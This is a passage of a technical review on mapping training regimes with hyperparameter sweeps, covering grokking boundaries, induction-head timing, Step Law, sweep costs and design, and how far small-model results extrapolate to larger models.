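Pracher's group trained 7,560 small networks, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23, and each run lasted 24,000 steps. They had a theory of where the boundary between memorization and grokking should lie:

1. After the network fits its training sums, weight decay keeps its outputs slightly too small, so a little error remains.
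2. This error continues to strengthen the features that the task needs, while weight decay shrinks them.
3. Once the features are strong enough, many held-out answers change from wrong to right at about the same time, and accuracy jumps.

When weight decay is weak, the speed of the second stage is proportional to the learning rate η times the weight decay λ. The lowest learning rate that lets a network generalize within T steps is then

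η* = c/(λT)

where c is a constant. With logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −1, so a network with ten times the weight decay needs only a tenth of the learning rate.

To measure the real boundary, Pracher and colleagues found, for each weight decay, the last learning rate at which the network memorized and the first at which it generalized. They placed the boundary at the geometric mean of the two. Where weight decay was weak, the measured boundary had a slope of −1.17. Their full formula, which corrects for stronger weight decay, gave a slope of −0.90 over the same range. They had fitted four constants in the formula to the same boundary, so the −0.90 is not an independent prediction.

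When weight decay increases tenfold, the measured boundary falls by a factor of about 15. The simple theory predicts a factor of 10, and the fitted formula predicts 8, so the formula's correction to the theory moves the prediction further from the measurement. Whatever the values of its four constants, the correction can only make the slope shallower than −1, because stronger weight decay always slows the growth of the features. The grid spacing doesn't explain the gap, since neighbouring learning rates differ by only 9 percent. The choice of seed might explain it, because every network started from the same weights and trained on the same sums.

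The timing of generalization fits the theory better. Among the runs that generalized, the delay was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The same was true in a second sweep of 1,890 small transformers. The median run there reached 80 percent held-out accuracy at about step 0.92/(ηλ), which is step 9,200 for a learning rate η of 1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001.

But this doesn't confirm the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues point out that simpler models whose features never change can have the same timing. Their better evidence comes from an intervention on 40 pairs of networks. In each pair, they pushed one network's features towards those of a trained network for only the first 3,000 steps. These networks reached 50 percent held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

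### Boundaries that depend on the length of training

The boundary learning rate η* depends on T, the number of training steps. Doubling the length of every run would halve η*, and many runs now labelled memorization would be labelled grokking instead. In this part of the map, memorization means only that the network had not generalized by the end of the run.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, gives an independent check. Xu trained transformers to do addition and multiplication with remainders at the same time, using six weight decays and three seeds for each. The learning rate was always 0.001, so the theory implies that the number of steps times the weight decay should be constant:

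| Weight decay | Average steps to generalize on addition | Steps × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |
| 0 | Never | – |

Xu divides these results into a fast and a slow regime, with a critical weight decay near 0.3. The last column gives little support for this division. The product barely changes as weight decay goes from 0.1 to 0.5, so one smooth relation covers both sides of the proposed boundary. Only the strongest weight decay departs from it.

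The models trained without weight decay may not form a separate regime either. By the same relation, a weight decay of 0.03 would require about 300,000 steps. The longest runs had only 250,000, so a model trained at 0.03 would probably have looked the same as one trained at zero.

Other boundaries should stay where they are however long training lasts. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, weight decay above a certain level (about 0.0007 on their map) stops the features from ever becoming strong enough. A researcher can distinguish the two kinds by extending some of the runs on the far side of a boundary.

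### Maps that change as data is added

Tian's group mapped learning rate against weight decay and added the amount of data as a third axis. They trained transformers to compute the remainder when xʸ is divided by 1,997. They drew one map for numbers below 97, another for numbers below 197, and so on up to 1,997, so that each dataset contained the previous one.

As the data grew, the memorization region shrank and disappeared, while a comprehension region appeared and expanded. No run on these maps showed grokking. The group also took remainders after division by 997, which they consider an easier task. On that task, grokking appeared at three intermediate amounts of data, but not with the least or the most. Changing only the amount of data can therefore move a model from one regime to another.

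Tian and colleagues explain this by comparing the set of weights that give a low training loss with the set that give a low validation loss. With little data, many weights give a low training loss but not a low validation loss, and a model can stay among them for a long time. More data rules out most of these weights. The two sets then nearly coincide, so a model that fits its training examples also generalizes.

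The maps are only indirect evidence for that account, since nobody can measure the volume of these sets in a real network. The group's formula also gives fewer training steps for larger datasets, from 150,000 for the smallest to about 62,000 for the largest. The confusion region grew with the data, and some of that growth may come from the shorter training.

### What shortcuts can hide

The most common way to save computing time in a sweep of thousands of runs is to train only one seed per grid point. But results can vary between seeds. When Xu trained models on three tasks at once with a weight decay of 0.1, the three seeds generalized on addition after 149,200, 162,900 and 227,500 steps. With a limit of 200,000 steps, two of them would count as grokking and the third as memorization, so the regime shown on a map with one seed would depend on which seed was used.

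Within each of the two 2026 maps, every run also starts from the same initial weights. This removes some noise, but those weights may affect neighbouring runs in similar ways, so the boundary can look smooth and still move when the seed changes. Repeating the whole grid of 7,560 networks with five new seeds would take 37,800 runs, while repeating only the four points nearest the boundary at each weight decay would take 1,800.

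Tian and colleagues took a further shortcut. For each learning rate, they raised the weight decay step by step. After two runs in a row ended in confusion, they labelled all stronger settings as confusion without training them. This is reasonable if weight decay that is too strong never becomes useful again, but it would miss any separate region at stronger weight decay. Separate regions can occur in these maps, as in the one by Pracher and colleagues, which has a detached patch at high learning rates that they left out when they fitted the boundary.

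Some plots that look like phase diagrams show how a model changes during training rather than how outcomes depend on settings. Xu plots each run against two measurements of the attention weights: how far a single direction dominates a weight matrix, and how much the product of two matrices depends on their order. Both change during training, so each run is a path rather than a point. Every run that grokked traced a similar loop. Such a plot can show that different runs go through the same stages, but a developer can't use it to choose a learning rate.

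### When induction heads form

For language models, the best-measured case is the formation of induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and repeated this with different batch sizes and context lengths (the number of tokens the model reads at once). Throughout training, they scored how strongly the best head attended to the token it should copy. They then fitted connected straight lines to the scores and took the first point where the slope changed as the moment induction heads emerged.

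Their fitted relation for the number of steps is

steps = 574,000/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780 steps, or 410 million tokens. The change therefore occurs 3.6 times earlier with the larger batch when measured in steps, but 9 times later when measured in tokens. A claim that some setting makes an ability appear "earlier" is ambiguous unless it specifies steps or tokens.

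The group varied one setting at a time because a full grid would have taken too much compute. They kept the batch size at 16 while changing the context length, and the context length at 1,024 while changing the batch size. This design can't show whether the two effects multiply, as the formula assumes. The Pythia models provide a useful check, with both a large batch (1,024 sequences) and a long context (2,048 tokens). For them, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, a third of the 2.5 billion in the 2022 work on induction heads. Part of the difference may be that the first corner marks the start of the rise. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which affected the timing in Howe's experiments.

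With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed. So short a passage rarely contains a pair of tokens twice, which leaves little to copy. To study this directly, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on generated text in which they controlled two properties. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage with some other token after them. *Reliability* is how often that same token follows again. Induction heads formed above a boundary at roughly

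reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10 percent of tokens are repeats of this kind, the same token has to follow about 37 percent of the time, but if only 1 percent are, it has to follow about 89 percent of the time. The axes of this phase diagram are properties of the text, so tuning the optimizer alone would not add the repetition a model needs to cross the boundary.

Making the heads form earlier also doesn't guarantee a better model. At a context length of 1,024, the final loss was lowest with batches of 64 sequences. With larger batches, the heads formed in fewer steps but the final loss was higher.

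### Checking whether a behaviour survives other settings

A sweep can also test whether a finding holds beyond the settings where researchers first saw it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of training data affects later safety training. They trained small transformers on two tasks, copying the first token of a string and copying the last. The models had to infer from examples which task applied. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with 90 percent of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix.

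All 100 seeds with the uneven start generalized, compared with 22 of the 100 with the constant mix. The group then fine-tuned the models that generalized to refuse one of the tasks. Models trained with the constant mix also began refusing the other task, while models with the uneven start mostly didn't. The constant mix had made both tasks depend on the same attention layer, so training a model to refuse one also affected the other.

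Bruijns and colleagues repeated these experiments over a range of hyperparameters and with four layers instead of two, and report that both results broadly held. At a few settings, though, the constant mix also produced separate mechanisms for the two tasks, and across the sweep, greater separation was associated with less unwanted refusal. This supports their explanation better than repeating the average result would. One weakness is that the original comparison of refusals includes only the 22 successful models from the constant mix, which may differ from the other 78 by more than chance.

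A second experiment used an artificial language with rules about which words may go together. For one group of models, the share of training sentences that broke the rules stayed at 40 percent throughout training. For the other, it rose from 5 to 80 percent. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences. But when a prompt triggered a rule, the models trained with the constant share assigned more probability to rule-breaking answers than the other group did. This difference held across several sets of rules, and a test based only on free writing would have missed it.

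### Are abrupt changes a sign of bad settings?

Because grokking lies between comprehension and memorization on their map, Liu and colleagues suggested that it is an undesirable regime caused by "improperly tuned hyperparameters". If other abrupt changes had the same cause, developers who tune carefully would rarely see them.

Their own experiments support this for grokking. When they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, a transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps, without the delay. Zhu's group also had to use unusual settings to get grokking on film reviews.

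Tian and colleagues disagree about the cause. They argue that the model and the data determine whether grokking is possible, and that hyperparameters only determine whether it happens in a given run. They kept every setting the same and changed which sums the model trained on. The model grokked when trained on a random half of all ordered sums. When they always put a + b and b + a in the same half, it did not generalize in any of ten repetitions. A random half includes about 75 percent of the distinct sums in at least one order, while the paired half includes only 50 percent.

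The paired-split result shows that the data matter, but the group tested that split at only one setting, with no weight decay, so other settings might compensate. In their intervention experiment, Pracher and colleagues also trained on half of the distinct sums, with the same divisor of 97, and their networks still reached 50 percent accuracy on the rest after a long delay. They used weight decay and a different kind of network, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A sweep of weight decay on the paired split would show whether the failure comes from the data or the setting.

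The objection is weaker for induction heads. They appeared at every batch size from 4 to 512 and at every context length above 16 tokens, so they don't depend on one unlucky choice. Calling a setting "badly chosen" also assumes that someone knows a better one. A developer training a model at a new scale usually gets one attempt, and may learn only afterwards that the weight decay was too low.

### When a change disappears, moves or stays put

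If a change disappears at some reasonable settings, the amount of data can't be its only cause, and a forecast based on it applies only to developers who use the other settings. This happened when Kim's group tuned the weight decay and larger models stopped doing worse on a fixed dataset. It matters whether the delay or the ability itself disappeared. Liu's transformer lost only the delay when trained with dropout, while Aoyama's models never gained the ability when trained with very short contexts. A change can also seem to disappear when it has only moved past the end of the run, as it probably would in Xu's models with very low weight decay.

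If a regime change occurs at different token counts as the hyperparameters vary, it is real over the range of the sweep, but no single token count describes it. Other developers can instead use the relation between the hyperparameters and the token count. For example, when the batch size doubles, induction heads form after about 1.5 times as many tokens. After such an adjustment, a safety test at the old token count could come too early.

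When a change happens at the same point in training across a sweep, the cause is more likely to be the data, the architecture or the task. For example, the timing of induction heads did not shift when Aoyama and colleagues varied model size. But a fault in the measurement can produce the same pattern, because a scoring rule that makes a smooth improvement look like a jump may do so at every learning rate. The sweep also needs enough settings to detect a shift. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant link between the timing of induction heads and the share of passages with repeated pairs, but the correlation was −0.64 (p = 0.12), so they could easily have missed a real shift.

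## What a sweep costs and how to design one

A researcher can estimate the cost of a sweep in advance from the 6ND formula. If every model has N parameters, the total is

C = 6 × N × (total tokens over all runs)

Suppose the question is where, between 1 and 32 billion tokens, a model with 100 million parameters learns some skill. A simple design trains separate models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion tokens, with five learning rates, three batch sizes and ten seeds. One run at each budget takes 63 billion tokens in total. With 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 combinations of settings and seeds, the sweep has 900 runs and processes 9.45 trillion tokens:

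C = 6 × 10⁸ × 9.45 × 10¹² ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

A processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of the advertised peak of an Nvidia H100, would need about 3,900 hours to run the sweep. The 32-billion-token runs would take half of that time. A sweep with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take 100 times as long, or about 390,000 hours.

### From hours to dollars

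Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran one of the largest published sweeps. They trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total and used nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They put the cost at over $1 million, or a little over a dollar an hour. At that price, the 900-run sweep would cost about $4,000.

The Tamil-language model in *Agaram 2.5B* cost about 4,765 dollars to train. At the same price per operation, the sweep would cost about 36,000 dollars, and the version with ten times the parameters and tokens would cost 3.6 million. These figures are about nine times the earlier estimate, partly because of differences in hourly prices and partly because of differences in how much of a processor's speed the training program uses.

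Small models tend to use processors inefficiently. The totals from Li and colleagues work out to about 100 million tokens per processor-hour. That is only 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, even if every model had 1 billion parameters, the largest size in their main experiments. At that speed, the 900 runs would take about 9,500 processor-hours instead of 3,900.

A processor with a higher hourly price can cost less per token. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) timed the same short run on two rented processors before starting their sweep. The A10 cost 1.7 times as much per hour as the T4 but was eight times as fast, so each token cost less than a quarter as much.

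The way N is counted can also cause errors. Lourie and colleagues include the output layer and the work of comparing positions in attention, because both take computing time. By their formula, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 needs as much computation per token as 133 million parameters, although its layers contain 85 million. Using the smaller number would underestimate the computation by more than a third.

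### What large sweeps spend their runs on

Most published sweeps serve purposes other than finding a regime change, and they divide their runs to suit those purposes. Li and colleagues, for example, tested their formulas by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. These runs took about 7 × 10²² operations in total, nearly 13 times as many as the whole 900-run design.

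For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens each. They wanted to compare 23 versions of a web dataset, so they varied the dataset, model size and token budget across runs. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three datasets, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations per model. They considered a full grid search infeasible and used formulas to adapt one well-tuned configuration to each model.

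These choices make sense for fitting a smooth curve, but finding a regime change takes more seeds. Using ten seeds multiplies the compute in the example by ten, so a researcher has to use less compute elsewhere.

### The best settings change with the amount of data

One tempting economy is to choose a learning rate and batch size once and keep them for every token budget. Li and colleagues measured how much the best values move. At each combination of model size and token budget, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The loss formed a bowl with a fairly flat bottom, and they fitted power laws to the positions of the lowest points:

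best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

Together these formulas are called *Step Law*. D is the token budget, the batch size is in tokens, and the learning rate is the peak of a cosine schedule. The formulas came from models with up to 1 billion parameters. One test point, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, was not used in the fit. At that point, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.1 percent of the lowest in the grid.

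For a model with 100 million parameters, the formulas give:

| Token budget | Best learning rate | Best batch size (tokens) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0021 | 80,000 | 12,500 |
| 10 billion | 0.0042 | 300,000 | 34,000 |
| 32 billion | 0.0059 | 580,000 | 55,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.0084 | 1,100,000 | 90,000 |

A hundred times as much data therefore raises the best learning rate about fourfold and the best batch size about fourteenfold.

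Ignoring this can produce something that looks like a regime change. Suppose a researcher uses the settings from the last row for every budget, with the 2,000 warmup steps that Li and colleagues used. The model trained on 1 billion tokens gets only about 900 steps, so its training ends while the learning rate is still rising. Warmup finishes only in runs longer than about 2.2 billion tokens. If a skill is missing at 1 billion tokens and present at 4 billion, the cause may be the unfinished warmup rather than the smaller amount of text.

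The settings from the first row cause the opposite problem. At 100 billion tokens, their learning rate is a quarter of the best value, and their batch size is one fourteenth of the best value. The model falls further behind a well-tuned one as the budget grows, and its loss curve may bend or level off. To check for this, the researcher can train one series of models with fixed settings and another with settings tuned for each budget. A change that appears only in the fixed series probably comes from the settings.

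Step Law doesn't cover weight decay, which Li and colleagues kept at 0.1. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) instead set it to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. That choice could matter a lot for a map of regimes because, in Pracher and colleagues' theory of grokking, the boundary lies at a learning rate of c/(λT), where λ is the weight decay. The boundary therefore falls as runs get longer if λ is fixed, but stays at c if λ = 1/T.

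### Why the formulas disagree

Other groups have found that the best learning rate falls as training data grows. Li and colleagues list a 2024 law from Microsoft in which the rate is proportional to D^(−0.32), so a hundred times as much data would cut it to less than a quarter.

They blame the disagreement on two habits in earlier work. The first is fitting the learning rate without also fitting the batch size. A larger batch usually tolerates a higher learning rate, so as the data grows, the best rate can rise if the batch grows too and fall if it doesn't. The second is ending the schedule at a tenth of the peak rate. A high peak then means a high final rate, which keeps the model from settling. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the best peak was lower with this ending than with a fixed final rate of 0.00001. A researcher who takes a learning rate from a formula therefore has to use the same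 schedule as well.

*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the best learning rate falls, in this case as computation grows. Some of this may be compatible with Step Law, because more computation often means a larger model. If N and D both increase tenfold, Step Law cuts the learning rate to about 39 percent of its old value. Zhou's group also defined the best settings differently, as those that reach a given loss with the least computation, and searched only three learning rates and three batch sizes.

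### Recalibrating Step Law for tiny models

A researcher who wants hundreds of seeds will probably use very small models, where Step Law fails. Romanyukov and colleagues tested it on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, trained on up to 537 million tokens of simple synthetic stories. Their 935 runs, including a few with 5 million parameters, took about 10¹⁸ operations by the 6ND formula, less than one five-thousandth of the compute for the 900-run design.

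Step Law's learning rate was too high in every case, typically by a factor of four. In the first part of the study, using the law's settings typically raised the loss by 3.6 percent over the best in the grid. Power laws still described the best values well, but with different constants:

best learning rate = 0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238

best batch size = 0.00036 × D^0.931

When the data grows 100-fold, the best batch size now grows about 73-fold instead of 14-fold. As in the original study, model size had no significant effect on the best batch size.

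The small size of the models may not be the only reason for the new constants. Romanyukov and colleagues also used a different kind of text, a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens, and a warmup that lasted 5 percent of each run instead of 2,000 steps. For 60 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, which is within Step Law's range, the new formula gives about half the learning rate that Step Law does. The two formulas would agree where their ranges meet if size were the only difference and a single power law held throughout.

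The steep growth in batch size also needs checking. With the smallest amount of data, the best batch was about 1,024 tokens for all four model sizes. That may be a real optimum, but the results would look the same if the grid stopped there. The group used one seed throughout, so they can't tell how much each optimum would vary between seeds.

Charles and colleagues spaced learning rates by a factor of √2 and batch sizes by a factor of 2. As a useful safeguard, whenever the best result was at the edge of a grid, they extended the grid until the best result was inside it.

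### How many settings to try

Lourie and colleagues asked how much tuning small models need before their losses follow a scaling law. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and set seven hyperparameters at random for each run, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and warmup length. They then fitted a scaling law to the best losses from searches of different sizes.

With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, there were signs of one, but the remaining bad settings added too much noise to estimate it. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it accurately predicted the losses of larger models. A researcher who stopped at 16 might have mistaken the scatter for irregular behaviour in small models or for a regime change.

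Larger models are more forgiving. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million parameters, 28.1 percent did. The probability of finding at least one such configuration is then:

| Configurations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
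| 64 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The smaller model needs about four times as many tries. (This is a loose standard, because 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 nats per token, more than the gain from ten times as much text in the earlier Chinchilla example.)

Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of settings that effectively matter. Near the best configuration, the loss changes a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the number of directions that matter falls towards one as models grow. In their idealized calculation, which leaves out noise between seeds, the gap between the best result found and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of tries and γ is the number of directions that matter. If 100 tries are enough when γ is 2, reaching the same gap takes 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3.

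The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. When the token budget grows in proportion to model size, doubling the parameters quadruples the training compute. One run with 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A search over 256 configurations at 4 million parameters uses less than half a percent of the compute of that one large run.

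Thorough tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the laws agreed near the data and disagreed far from it. This happens because errors in the measured losses affect a forecast more the further it extrapolates. Suppose a researcher measures the loss at four sizes, each twice the last, and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the result for the largest size is slightly too high, a forecast one doubling beyond it is off by the whole error, and a forecast four doublings beyond it is off by 1.9 times the error. An error at the smallest size shifts these forecasts in the opposite direction, by 0.5 and 1.4 times the error.

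Because this paper fixes its seeds, it can't show how much of the variation between configurations comes from chance. Random search is a good way to find the lowest loss, but mapping regimes also requires runs in the regions where training goes badly.

### Ways to spend less

**Transferring settings from small models.** In a wider layer, each output is a sum of more numbers, so the same change to every weight moves the output further. *Maximal update parameterization*, a method from 2022, compensates by scaling the initial weights and the learning rates of different parts of the model according to width, so the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the model gets wider. Romanyukov and colleagues summarize the original work as finding that settings from a model with about 40 million parameters worked well for one with 6.7 billion, and that the search added about 7 percent to the compute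 used for training.

The method requires changes to the model's code, and it doesn't specify how the learning rate should change with the amount of data. It would save nothing in the 900-run design, where all the models are the same size. In the larger version, if one transferred setting replaced all 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sweep would take about 26,000 hours instead of 390,000.

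But the researcher would then have one point at each budget instead of a map, and couldn't tell whether the change moves with the learning rate. A compromise is to test five combinations: the predicted one and those one step above and below it in each setting. This takes a third as much compute as the full grid.

Formulas fitted to small models can also predict settings for larger ones, without changes to the model. Charles and colleagues tuned models with up to 2.4 billion parameters and used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion. Results from these larger models supported the forecast that a new training method would beat the standard one. But the group didn't search around the predicted settings at those sizes, so nobody knows how close they were to the best. Zhou's group claims that predicting settings from small models reduced the compute needed for their search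 by 70 to 90 percent.

With the warmup-stable-decay schedule, one long run can supply the models for every token budget. Lourie and colleagues branched off copies at eight evenly spaced points in the run and decayed each copy's learning rate, which lengthened its training by 25 percent. This takes 38 percent of the tokens that eight separate runs would need.

In the 900-run design, the saving is smaller because the longest run accounts for most of the tokens. The main run uses 25.6 billion tokens and the six decays add 12.6 billion, for a total of 38.2 billion instead of 63 billion.

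The branches also share a batch size, but the best batch size predicted by Step Law grows sevenfold as training data grows from 1 to 32 billion tokens. Three batch sizes can't cover that range with a margin on both sides. Four would be enough if each were four times the last, from about 33,000 to 2.1 million tokens, but adding the fourth cancels half the savings from branching.

A less obvious drawback of branching is that branches from the same main run are not independent. If a run does unusually well early on by chance, all its later branches share that advantage. Ten main runs with six branches each give ten independent samples, and a researcher who treats them as 60 will be too confident about where the regime change occurs.

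A sweep can use fewer training tokens by sampling finely only near the boundary. Suppose most models lack the skill at 4 billion tokens and most have it at 8 billion. The researcher can train at 5.7 billion, halfway between on a logarithmic scale, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. This locates the change to within a factor of 1.19 in tokens. For one setting and seed, the original six budgets and the two new ones take about 75 billion tokens, while a grid with the finer spacing throughout would take 196 billion.

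This kind of search works only if there is a single boundary, and it can go wrong if the result at each point varies with the random seed. One unlucky run at 5.7 billion tokens would send the search into the wrong half. The researcher should decide each step by the share of seeds that succeed, then confirm the final position with new seeds, because the search tends to settle where the first seeds happened to give different results.

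Programs that choose their own next experiment don't solve this problem, since most of them look for the best result. *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes one that Imbue, an AI developer, used before training a 70-billion-parameter model. The program uses the results and compute use of earlier runs to predict which settings will do well for the compute they need, and tries those next. Imbue used it for over 1,400 runs to choose a data mix, and then for over 400 runs to work out how settings should change with scale.

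In the second set, a group of the runs that used more compute had sudden loss spikes. Imbue traced the spikes to the models' width rather than the learning rate, so such a search can reveal a boundary by accident. It can also produce false patterns. For example, larger experiments showed no benefit from a web-text filter that had seemed very helpful in the first set.

Using released checkpoints requires no new training. Besides the PolyPythia runs, researchers can use all 255 models from Held and colleagues. However, researchers can't choose the settings of released models. Held's group made the hyperparameters depend on each model's width and computing budget, so the settings change along with scale, and researchers can't use these models to separate the two effects. Released models are most useful for finding roughly where a change might be before running a sweep around it.

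**Choosing a less noisy measure.** A measure with half the spread between runs needs only a quarter as many seeds for the same precision. Held and colleagues measured models' loss on the correct answers to MMLU questions. When they scored only the answer's letter, compute explained 28 percent of the variation between models. When they scored the letter and text together, compute explained 61 percent, and the highest accuracy was nearly the same (81.3 percent instead of 82.0).

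Imbue had a similar problem with small models, which gave very low probabilities to all the answer letters, so it briefly fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions before testing it. This method gives clear results, but it measures what the model can do after fine-tuning, and a skill may appear at a different token budget in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

### A step-by-step protocol

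The following version of the 100-million-parameter sweep combines several of these savings. The number of runs at each step is a reasonable choice rather than an established standard.

1. Write down the skill, a continuous measure of it, the rule for labelling a run, and what result would count against a regime change. Check released models for a rough idea of where to look.
2. Time one short run on the processor that will do the work, and use the measured speed to estimate the total cost.
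3. Train 40 pilot models on 1 billion tokens each, with eight learning rates and five batch sizes. If the best result is at an edge, extend the grid.
4. Choose five learning rates and four batch sizes that leave room for the best values to move as the budget grows. For each of the 20 combinations, train three seeds at a constant learning rate, and branch off a decay for each of the six budgets. Save the full state of the main runs often enough to add branches later.
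5. Plot the measure for every run separately. For each budget, mark the combination with the lowest loss, and compare the path through these points with a path at fixed settings.
6. If the labels change between two budgets, add branches between them and halve the interval twice.
7. Train seven new seeds for each combination, but only as far as the upper end of the interval. Use these seeds alone to confirm the position of the change.
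8. Choose one combination near the change and train ten seeds from scratch at the budgets on either side, with a complete schedule for each run. If the change disappears, the branching may have caused it.
9. Repeat the important part at a second model size, with the predicted settings and one step either side.
10. Publish the settings, seeds and results of every run, including those that diverged.

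If the change lies between 4 and 8 billion tokens, steps 3 to 8 take about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed for the original design, that is about 1,700 hours. The original needed 3,900 hours and would have located the change only to within a factor of two. However, three seeds per combination in step 4 can easily miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of five. If the skill is dangerous and a rare early success matters, the researcher should use the saved time to run more seeds at the smaller budgets, where each run is shortest.

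## What small-scale maps say about larger models and untested behaviour

Suppose a sweep finds that models with 100 million parameters learn a dangerous skill between 4 and 8 billion tokens. A developer who is training a much larger model would like to know when to start testing for the skill, and whether the finished assistant will have it. The small-scale map answers these questions only if four premises are true:

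1. The larger model goes through the same change.
2. The developer can work out from the small models where the change will come.
3. The sweep measured the behaviour that matters.
4. Behaviour seen after pretraining survives later training.

The inference holds only if all four premises are true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four were.

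Induction heads best support the first two premises, since Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when they form. But some changes don't occur in small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 never learned the class-based labelling that the 7B version did, so a map made with the smaller model would have had no boundary to extrapolate.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

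The figure of 39 percent for tasks that improve predictably comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They took results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had tested models of many sizes on 46 tasks, and looked at how each score changed with the loss. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to

score = a · e^(cL) + b

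where L is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants. Eighteen of the 46 tasks did. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed along an S-curve. Only the S-curves look like the thresholds that a map of regimes is meant to find, so the result does not mean that 61 percent of abilities appear suddenly.

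The classification behind the 39 percent figure describes how well a curve fits all the models together, so the figure isn't a success rate for forecasts. A forecast would have to fit the curve to the small models alone and then predict the large ones, which is harder.

The shape of the curve can also depend on how researchers run the test. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, which used different model designs, prompts and, for some tasks, numbers of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved smoothly in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out a third task because the first study's testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct. A developer who repeats a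 small-scale test on a large model therefore has to keep the test the same, down to the number of answer options.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss is easier to extrapolate than task scores, although small errors grow the further one extrapolates. If models with equal loss had equal abilities, a forecast of loss would also be a forecast of abilities.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this idea with over 6,000 checkpoints, from their own models of around 420 million parameters and from public ones. They compared the loss on general text, x, with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, y. The two followed

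y = K · (x − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the training at a time. Model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly moved the curve. The tokenizer and the architecture moved it slightly, and the training data moved it a lot.

This is encouraging for anyone who maps hyperparameters, but the test of optimizer settings covered only two learning rates and two weight decays. It didn't include the extreme settings where maps of grokking show memorization or confusion.

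The effect of the data is clear from four models that each processed about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer and Mamba is not. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader collection of web text:

| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
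| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the MMLU exam questions differ by more than 3. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the MMLU loss by at most 0.3.

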